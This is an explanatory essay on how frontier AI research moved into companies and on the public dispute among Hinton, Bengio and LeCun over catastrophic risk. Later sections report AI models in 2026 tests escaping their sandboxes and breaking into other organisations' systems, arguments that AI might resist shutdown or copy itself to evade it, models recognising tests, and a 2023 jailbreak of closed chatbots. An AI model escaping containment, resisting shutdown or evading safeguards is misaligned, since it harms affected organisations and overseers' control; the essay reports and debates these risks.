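A conference can judge only the work that researchers send it. This hardly mattered in 2012, because universities still did much of the best AI research and published it. That autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. They presented the work at NeurIPS in December. They had trained their neural network for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games, so any computer science department could afford the equipment to repeat it.

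In March 2013 Google bought the small company that Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had set up, and all three went to work at Google. By the end of that year Facebook had hired Yann LeCun of New York University to run its new AI laboratory, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the wider shift of AI research into companies in a 2023 article for *Science*, which also tracked the research's outputs. MIT IDE's summary, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, says companies increasingly dominated computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers.

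| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' share of the ten largest AI models (three-year average) | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
| Leading results on standard tests that companies achieved, alone or with universities | 62% before 2017 | 91% from 2020 |
| New North American AI doctorates who went to companies | 21% in 2004 | almost 70% in 2020 |
| Papers at leading conferences with a company author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |

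Frontier model development moved into companies much more than conference publishing did. In 2020 most papers at the leading conferences still had no company author, so the conferences looked much as they always had, even though companies were now building the systems most in need of outside judgment.

Frontier research moved into companies mainly because it became so expensive. By 2021 the average company model for recognising images was 29 times the size of the average academic one. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI that year, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion, though the company figure probably covers a good deal besides research. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that said it would be free of the need to make money. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm because it wanted to raise far more money for computing power and staff.

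AI has never had much of the rough division of labour that biology had, in which universities did the basic research and companies turned it into products. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google was using it in products almost immediately. A company that dominates applied AI therefore also does much of the basic science.

### Who builds and owns the largest systems

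The latest count is even more lopsided. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, companies and universities together built five, other organisations built two, and universities on their own built one. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power and money behind AI. Its staff pick models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or wide citation, so the list is not a census. A count that included every model trained by a doctoral student would look very different, but few of those models raise questions that a government needs answered.

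The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations set up in 2025, gives almost the same share, attributing 91 per cent of notable models to companies. Its counts of American and Chinese models, 59 and 35, are higher than Stanford's 50 and 30, perhaps because Epoch keeps adding models to its database after the year ends.

Companies also own most of the computing power in large AI clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their share rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 to about 15 per cent. The true gap may be wider, because companies publish less about their systems. However, public bodies with enough money can rent time on private machines, so the ownership figures understate the computing power available to them.

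AI computing power is also concentrated in a few countries. The UN panel reports that in 2025 the United States hosted 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A scientific body in London or Paris could have the respect of every researcher in Europe, but very little frontier training would be within its government's reach.

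### What one frontier training run would take at a university

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and in July 2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) used the same estimate when it asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. Some later models have probably passed Grok 4, but their developers have not published how much computation they used.

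Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the period, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so it is reasonable to assume 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip for this calculation. A good university cluster might have 1,000 such chips.

- The cluster performs 1,000 × 4×10¹⁴ = 4×10¹⁷ useful operations a second.
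- The run therefore takes 5×10²⁶ ÷ 4×10¹⁷ = 1.25×10⁹ seconds.
- A year has about 3.2×10⁷ seconds, which makes roughly 40 years.

This assumes that the cluster never breaks down and that nobody else at the university needs it. xAI's first Colossus cluster had about 200,000 chips in 2025, and at the same speed they would finish the run in about ten weeks. If the university instead rented chips at $2 an hour, the run would need almost 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million.

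Few academics have 1,000 chips. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) cites a 2024 survey which found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time and that 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Four chips would take about 10,000 years.

The estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain, and those for some other models are more so. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and thinks the true number was probably between 5×10²⁵ and 2×10²⁶, a fourfold range. But even if the Grok 4 figure were three times too high, the university would still need 13 years for the training run. Epoch finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a frontier training run one year after Grok 4's would take the university's cluster about 200 years.

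The figure also covers only the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5's final run than on GPT-4.5's, but probably more once experiments are counted. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An outsider who managed to repeat the final run would know nothing about the failed attempts, from which researchers often learn what a method does.

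A university would not need the full 40 years to learn something useful about frontier models, since studying how such systems behave doesn't require an exact copy of Grok 4, and newer chips are faster than the H100. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took something like 2×10²⁵ operations, which would occupy the same cluster for about a year and a half. But Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site could do more than 20 such runs every month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

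### Where the researchers went

The figures on people are less one-sided than those on machines. Among new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada who took jobs in companies, universities or government, the share going to companies fell from a record 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The number going to companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number going to academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford's editors think this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

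The new figures weaken the idea, but only for people in their first job. The survey does not show how many professors left, and Ahmed and his co-authors found that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. Academic jobs may also have risen partly because companies hired fewer beginners, in which case the rise is weak evidence of what graduates would have preferred. Almost two-thirds of graduates still joined companies, which is a large majority. But the new figures do rule out a simple account in which universities run out of AI researchers.

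Pay is harder to compare because companies seldom publish it. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing for that year, when it was still purely a non-profit and had to disclose its top salaries. A senior computer science professor in the United States might earn around $200,000. These sums have since grown, though by how much is disputed. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few very senior people could expect anything like that. Such offers go to a few dozen people, but they are the people whom anyone convening AI researchers would most want to attend.

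### What concentration takes away from a scientific body

The move into companies most directly reduced outside researchers' access to evidence. A biologist in 1975 who doubted a colleague's result could repeat the experiment, but an AI researcher outside the leading companies cannot repeat a frontier training run and usually cannot inspect one. According to Stanford's survey, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. The UN panel adds that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. A committee of eminent professors assessing the dangers of a new model would depend on what the company's staff decided to tell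 it.

Public funders also can no longer govern most frontier research through grant conditions. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of academic computer science, could attach rules to its AI grants, as the NIH did for gene splicing. Those rules would have covered only the one university model on Stanford's list and perhaps parts of the five joint ones. Companies pay for the rest out of revenue and investors' money, so they can ignore the NSF without losing funding.

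In some ways the dependence has reversed, and academic researchers now rely on the companies. *After the Award* (2026) found ten schemes, open to applications on public terms, that offer academic and non-profit researchers frontier models or the computing power to work on AI. Frontier companies ran six, universities or consortia ran three, and a public agency ran one. A company that disliked an academic's findings could in principle decline their next application. The survey contains no evidence that any company has done so, but a researcher planning a critical study has to consider the possibility.

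Independent experts on frontier models are also hard to find. Most of the leading ones work for the companies that build the models, and many hold shares, so a recommendation to slow down could cost them a great deal of money. The molecular biologists who judged the risks of gene splicing in 1975 were also assessing their own research, but their fortunes did not yet depend on selling it. Herbert Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first big gene-splicing company, until 1976.

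A body that convenes experts on frontier AI can leave out company staff and lose much of the knowledge, or include them and accept conflicts of interest. The US academies make an exception for conflicted experts whom they cannot replace, and it might apply on nearly every committee about frontier AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, four of the UN panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments had broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of those companies. These four cannot outvote the others, but they may well know the most about how the largest models work.

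A voluntary halt by academic researchers would also have much less effect now than in 1974. Nearly everyone who could splice genes then worked in universities or public institutes, but if every AI professor in the world stopped training models next week, companies would carry on with almost all of the frontier work. Universities train the companies' recruits and supply some of their ideas, but losing these would take years to affect them. A halt now needs the consent of a few chief executives, each of whom has reason to worry that a rival will keep going.

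The concentration of frontier research in companies also affects whether governments can judge scientific advice. The UN panel finds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. An official who received a scientific statement about frontier models would often have to ask the companies whether it was right. Agreed procedure, the remaining source of authority, is largely intact, because scientists can still draft a text and vote on it regardless of who owns the computers.

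### Open models, outside critics and drug regulators

This argument is too strong in some places, because companies also release open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. By most estimates, the best of them trail the best closed models by months rather than years. A university that could never train such a model can examine its internals and retrain it to test how easily its safeguards can be removed, without asking permission.

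Researchers outside the companies have good evidence about systems slightly behind the frontier and poor evidence about the frontier itself. A few months' delay hardly matters for some questions, such as how language models represent facts. It matters a good deal for judging whether a new capability is safe to release, because by the time outsiders can study the capability in an open model, the closed model has long been on sale.

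Open weights also don't show how the developers made the model. The UN panel notes that outsiders can adapt such a model but cannot reproduce it without the training data and other components. A few developers publish everything, including the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, which releases its Olmo models with data and code. According to Stanford's survey, an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters (another name for weights) performs comparably on several tests to Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many. This seems a little generous, since Olmo 3 scored 78 per cent on the mathematics competition that the survey charts, while the leading companies' models scored over 90.

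Open weights let a scientific body learn more about a model, but they make its lack of leverage worse. Once a company has published a model, it has almost no way to stop people from removing the safeguards, and no scientific body could recall it.

Academics also keep finding important flaws in models they do not control, and they can do it without a frontier computing cluster. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and the companies improved their products. In 2023 a group at Carnegie Mellon University used small open-weight models to compute strings of characters that made ChatGPT and other closed chatbots answer requests they were supposed to refuse.

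More computing power does not necessarily give a paper more influence. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) draws this conclusion from papers at leading conferences on language processing. It acknowledges that Hao and colleagues had found the opposite tendency for large general-purpose models, where papers with more chips were more likely to do well. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) cites a finding that papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as those without. These findings could all be true if extra chips matter mainly for research on the largest models.

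A scientific body could assemble researchers from outside the companies who have real findings to report. Those findings mostly concern products already in use, and companies decide whether to act on them.

The comparison with medicines is the strongest argument against treating private ownership as the root of the problem. Drug companies, like AI companies, know far more about their products than outsiders do. But a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial data, and since 1962 it has had to show that the drug is effective as well as safe. The FDA can inspect trial sites and refuse approval. In difficult cases it asks a committee of outside experts to question the company in public.

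The FDA's expert committees advise on drugs but do not decide whether to approve them. In November 2020 one committee judged the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, to be inadequate. The FDA approved the drug the following June anyway, and three committee members resigned. Still, the committee had seen the data, which a comparable committee on AI could not expect. The UN panel also compares AI with drugs and aircraft, and says that without the kind of independent assessment those products undergo, assurance about AI "largely depends on developer goodwill".

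If that is right, the concentration of research in companies removed the leverage that biologists had through public funding, but a legal duty to hand over evidence could replace it, since such a duty would also bind laboratories that take no public money. AI would still be harder to regulate than medicine. Regulators know roughly what a drug trial should measure, whereas the UN panel reports that AI developers set their own risk thresholds without standard tests or outside checks, and that some models can recognise when someone is testing them. Medicine also has many more independent experts. Ahmed and his colleagues noted that private funders and public or charitable funders had split drug research roughly evenly in recent decades, so a regulator can find specialists who do not work for the company it is examining.

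### Public computing for researchers

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving academics computing power. The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply to use computers, models and data that government agencies and companies contribute. By September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, it had supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private partners. The NSF was setting up an operations centre in San Diego to run NAIRR permanently, although Congress had still not given it permanent legal status.

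In January 2023 the official task force that designed the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) had proposed a larger program, at $2.6 billion over six years. OpenAI was projected to spend more than three times that on research computing in 2025 alone.

The NSF describes NAIRR by its projects and partners rather than its number of chips, so NAIRR cannot be compared directly with a frontier cluster. The table includes two European public machines to give an idea of scale. The calculations assume, as before, that each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and that a single project has the whole machine to itself, which does not happen in practice.

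| Machine | Chips | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| What a typical academic can use | 4 | About 10,000 years |
| University cluster in the example | 1,000 | About 40 years |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol, UK | About 5,400 | About 7 years |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | About 24,000 | About 20 months |
| xAI's first Colossus cluster in 2025 | About 200,000 | About 10 weeks |

A large public supercomputer could train something close to a frontier model of two or three years ago if its managers gave it no other work for several months. But hundreds of projects share these machines, and most have other purposes, such as modelling the climate or proteins.

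In 2026 the NSF announced another programme, worth $100 million, to help set up as many as ten regional AI infrastructure hubs, because it considers access "highly uneven" across the country. At $2 a chip-hour, that would rent about a seventh of the computing used to train Grok 4. The NSF intends to spend most of the money on coordination, technical staff and training for academics, and expects states, universities, companies and charities to provide the machines.

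Earlier public computing mostly helped universities that were already well resourced. From 2014 to 2023, universities in the top official category for research activity had about 71 per cent of the users of the NSF's national computing resources and about three-quarters of the time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*. Awards can also overstate what researchers get. *After the Award* notes that a scheme may count an account as access even when the university has not cleared the researcher's group to use it, or when its rules forbid putting the relevant data into it.

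Ellen Zegura, then acting head of the NSF's computing directorate, said in January 2026 that there would be capacities "at the very highest end that NSF will be priced out of", according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wanted to secure the next level down for as many researchers as possible. She thought that would be enough if they stayed within "shooting distance" of the frontier, so that someone with a new idea could test it and then take it to a bigger player. This is a sensible aim for a science funder. Researchers at that level could check many of the companies' published claims and train their own models to test a suspected hazard. But they could not examine an unreleased model, and the NSF could set conditions only for the people who use its machines.

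## The Turing Award winners' split over catastrophic risk, 2023–2026

Researchers outside the companies may be unable to examine an unreleased model, but some are famous enough for governments to listen to. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that led to today's systems. Since 2023 they have disagreed in public about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or extinction. If the three had agreed on what to do about AI's dangers, they might have done for AI what Paul Berg and his co-signatories did for gene splicing in 1974.

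### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 after ten years there. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted responsibly. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer believed this.

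Hinton argues that copies of one digital model can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by exchanging numbers directly. People teach one another mostly by talking, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second. Even if a machine learned no better than a person, it would therefore soon know far more than any person. He also argues that it might seek control nobody had told it to seek, because more control over its surroundings would usually help it achieve whatever goal its developers set. He can think of few cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent, the main one being a baby controlling its mother.

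In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, a figure he has elsewhere called a gut feeling. That month he received a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics and said at the banquet in Stockholm, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control."

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had encountered the argument about control years earlier. He reviewed a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and accepted its reasoning, but he believed that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He describes what changed in a 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language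 impressed him more. GPT-4 then reasoned better, probably with more computing power and training but no fundamental change in design. He had also been working for two years on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning these systems lacked. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

Bengio worried about misuse as well as loss of control. Someone with little money or skill could retrain a harmless-looking model for a malicious purpose, and programmers had already turned chatbots into agents that act on the internet. After reading more of the safety research, he concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". He argues that nobody can rule out a catastrophe and that there may be little time to prepare, but he does not claim to have shown that one is likely.

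### LeCun's case against alarm

LeCun had already rejected this kind of argument in a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, in which he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and some of them a drive for status, but AI never had to evolve. On this view, a machine has only the objectives its designers give it, and those can include guardrails. LeCun expects AI to become safe much as jet engines did, through years of work on real machines, and thinks nobody can do that work for a design that does not exist yet. In May 2024 he wrote that researchers needed the hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat" before urgently working out how to control machines much smarter than people.

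He also thinks the leading companies have chosen the wrong design. He wants "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings work and what their own actions will cause. He told CNBC that he did not expect "generalized reliable agentic systems until they're based on world models", according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"*. But in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", which overlaps with Bengio's range.

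LeCun also sees harm in slowing research. In April 2023 he discussed the proposed pause with Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also opposed it, and said that delaying research and development looked to him like "a new wave of obscurantism", according to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. At VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, he compared critics of AI to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press, and accused companies such as Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

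Hinton's point about control is a direct reply to the 2019 essay. A machine without any survival instinct might still resist being switched off, because it could not then finish its task. LeCun answers that designers can make the guardrails part of the task. That would work if the guardrails held in situations the designers had not foreseen, but Bengio claims that nobody yet knows how to write such guardrails. LeCun's argument shows only that a drive for control need not arise. Hinton's argument shows how one could arise but gives no way to calculate how probable that is.

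The three men's financial interests do not show who is right either. Until late 2025 LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away the weights of its Llama models and would have lost from restrictions on open release. He had pressed Meta to support open release. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised about $1.03 billion to build world models, so he now gains if investors doubt language models, though he made the same technical argument well before founding it. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds guardrails for AI agents and relies on donors who take the danger seriously. Hinton has no employer, but he kept an investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models that a halt to AI research would probably hurt.

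### Yao, Barto and Sutton

Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *The Economist* reported in 2024 that he considered AI a greater threat to human existence than nuclear or biological weapons. With Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua, he convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yao's position counts against the view that the worry is a Californian obsession. But he works at a state university, and he has less freedom to criticise his own country's AI plans than Hinton has to criticise Google.

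Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning, a method of training systems by rewarding them. Barto signed both of the main public warnings of 2023. When the ACM announced the prize in March 2025, he said that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was bad engineering.

Sutton, of the University of Alberta, joined Keen Technologies, a start-up that aims to build human-level AI, in 2023. In a talk that year he called the succession from humanity to AI inevitable and said people should prepare for it without fear. He has since argued that nobody can stop the research, because nobody speaks for humanity as a whole. He expects researchers to work out eventually how intelligence functions and not to stop at the human level, after which the most intelligent beings will gradually gain power and resources. Hinton could accept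 most of these claims but dreads the outcome, while Sutton thinks people could regard the machines as their offspring. Sutton shares LeCun's low opinion of language models, so the laureates do not divide neatly into two camps.

### The two letters of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2017 Asilomar principles, was the first public test of where the laureates stood. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. The letter, dated 22 March, had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Bengio and Barto signed, as did the physicist John Hopfield, who later shared the Nobel Prize with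 Hinton. LeCun refused. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign either, and later explained that people in China would not stop if Americans did.

At a press conference after the letter's release, Bengio conceded that "six months is not going to be enough", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. No leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, a signatory, launched xAI that July.

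A footnote in the pause letter lists human germline modification and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) among the technologies that society has paused, but it omits recombinant DNA, the closest precedent in form. Paul Berg's group had asked colleagues to postpone two defined types of recombinant DNA experiment, and some of its members were about to do those experiments themselves. Most signatories of the pause letter, however, were asking other people to stop, and the letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", is hard to measure before a model is trained.

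The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May 2023. In one sentence, it called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Barto signed, as did two other Turing Award winners, Martin Hellman and Joseph Sifakis, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted at the time that Meta and LeCun were absent.

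The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such worries and to show how many shared them. The statement worked on that measure, and it showed how far opinion had moved since 2008–09, when Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired an AAAI panel on which one group proposed explaining to the public how unlikely a loss of control was. Horvitz signed the statement, and Selman had signed the pause letter. But the statement was a single short sentence, which chief executives could sign without changing anything they did.

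In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate before a paying audience in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About two-thirds of the audience sided with Bengio both before and after, with a small shift towards LeCun. This was the closest the award's winners came to arguing the question under agreed rules, and the voters were members of the public.

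### From warnings to proposals, 2024–2025

Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 co-authors detailed the warning in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They feared that AI systems pursuing harmful goals could win people's trust, acquire resources and copy themselves across computer networks to avoid being shut down. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted developers of the most capable systems to have to show that their plans kept risks acceptable. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally dangerous systems, limit the systems' autonomy, and halt work in response to worrying abilities until protections were adequate, according to SciTechDaily.

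They also proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached set levels of capability and relax if progress slowed. This deals with some of the disagreement about forecasts, because someone who shares LeCun's doubts about language models can accept a strict rule for a capability they do not expect those models to reach. People would still have to agree on the trigger and on who measures it. The authors had all chosen to sign, so the article represented one side of the argument. No agency was waiting to adopt its proposals.

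That September, after a meeting in Venice, the International Dialogues on AI Safety called on countries to set up authorities that would respond to AI incidents and cooperate with one another. In the longer run, the group wanted a new international body, Fortune (2024) reported.

In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed another Future of Life Institute statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. More than 1,500 people had soon signed, including Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join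 global call*. Nobody has the job of deciding when scientists have reached that consensus, and the same is true of the consensus that the 2015 statement on genome editing required.

### The statement that Bengio and LeCun both signed

LeCun is willing to sign some warnings about AI. On 13 July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published *We Must Act Now*, signed by more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives, including 16 Nobel laureates. Silicon Canals lists both Bengio and LeCun among the signatories. The signatories agreed that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could displace many workers and also greatly raise living standards. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it.

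The statement suggests that the two men are closer on the pace of progress than their public quarrels imply, but it doesn't show that they agree on what to do. The signatories did not specify which guardrails they wanted or who should pay for retraining, and they did not ask for a pause. The Asilomar principles won agreement in the same way. The statement did not concern catastrophic risk. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

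### The letter of 13 October 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models being tested at leading companies escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, responded with an open letter. It was more specific than the earlier letters, and security researchers helped write it. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said he and his colleagues drafted it after talking to people in both the AI and security communities (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

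The signatories wanted an international body, mainly to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents. Organisations would report every containment failure, and the registry would eventually become public. Developers would at first keep frontier models air-gapped, meaning physically cut off from outside networks, and under independent oversight. The signatories asked anyone developing or testing models able to carry out cyberattacks to adopt strict containment at once, without waiting for governments. They considered companies' voluntary commitments insufficient.

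LeCun did not sign the letter. A Reuters report carried by CNA noted this alongside his view that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and no sign of an existential risk, but did not quote him on the letter. Two weeks earlier, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he had told Forlini (2026) that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

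The letter's signatories partly agreed with LeCun, describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better sandboxes could have prevented. Anyone who thinks the sandboxes were horribly designed has a good reason to want a standard for them, whatever they believe about extinction. LeCun's record suggests he would still object to an international regulator or compulsory air gaps, but his stated view of the incidents is not an argument against the containment standard.

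Of all the laureates' letters, this one comes closest to what the biologists produced in 1975. An inspector could check whether a computer is connected to the internet, much as one could check a laboratory for an air lock. The signatories also asked for evidence, which they lacked most, since outsiders know about these incidents mainly from what companies choose to disclose. However, no public funder could make a company comply the way the NIH could make its grant-holders comply.

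Earlier statements by two politicians suggested how governments might react. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested creating an international "technology stability board" whose tasks would include incident reporting. A few days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had told Reuters that the EU's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue AI.

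### What other researchers think

Surveys of the wider field give a different picture from either side's rhetoric. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest such survey when it appeared, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues, including NeurIPS. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts ran the survey in autumn 2023 and offered a payment for taking part, and about 15 per cent of those contacted replied. The median respondent put the chance that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 5 per cent. The mean was about 16 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, the bottom of Hinton's range. However, 68 per cent of respondents thought good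 outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

The wording of the questions affected the answers a good deal. When Grace and colleagues asked another group about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent, twice the first group's. The narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one, so many researchers evidently had no settled number in mind. The team also found that the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, while the median date by which they could fully automate every occupation was 2116, though the two questions are very similar.

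AAAI's panel on the future of AI research published its own survey in March 2025. The 475 respondents had chosen to take part, and about two-thirds were academics, so the results are a rough guide to academic opinion and a poor guide to opinion inside the companies. Some 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI, which supports LeCun's technical view as it stood then. And 70 per cent opposed halting research on human-level AI until researchers could fully control such systems. Full control is a demanding condition, and some who rejected it might accept a milder one. But most respondents did not want to leave the industry alone. They put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of human-level AI, and 82 per cent wanted public ownership of such AI if private companies developed it. Both surveys are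 old for a field that moves this fast, and they predate the incidents of 2026.

In one of two smaller studies of why experts disagree, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool people can control, and the other saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Although 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the name for Hinton's point that different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gaining control. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field argues from this that the concepts should be taught better, which may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it.

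In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would narrow disagreement about AI risk. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, many of them forecasters with strong records, spent eight weeks reading and debating. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. At the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The participants mostly understood one another's arguments and still disagreed. Their forecasts were much closer over a thousand years and for a broader range of bad outcomes, with medians of 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Twenty-two people are too few to generalise from, but the result suggests that discussion alone might not bring Hinton and LeCun to agree.

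### Facts, forecasts and values

The laureates' quarrel mixes questions that evidence can settle soon with others that it cannot settle at all.

| Question | Hinton and Bengio | LeCun | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did poor containment cause the 2026 incidents? | Yes, in some cases | Yes | Fact |
| When might human-level AI arrive? | Within 5 to 20 years (Bengio, 2023) | "Several years if not a decade" (2024) | Forecast |
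| Can language models get there? | Perhaps, with additions | No | Forecast |
| Would such a system seek control? | It might, as a means to other ends | Only if people designed it badly | Forecast |
| Should anyone slow research before there is proof of danger? | Yes | No | Value |

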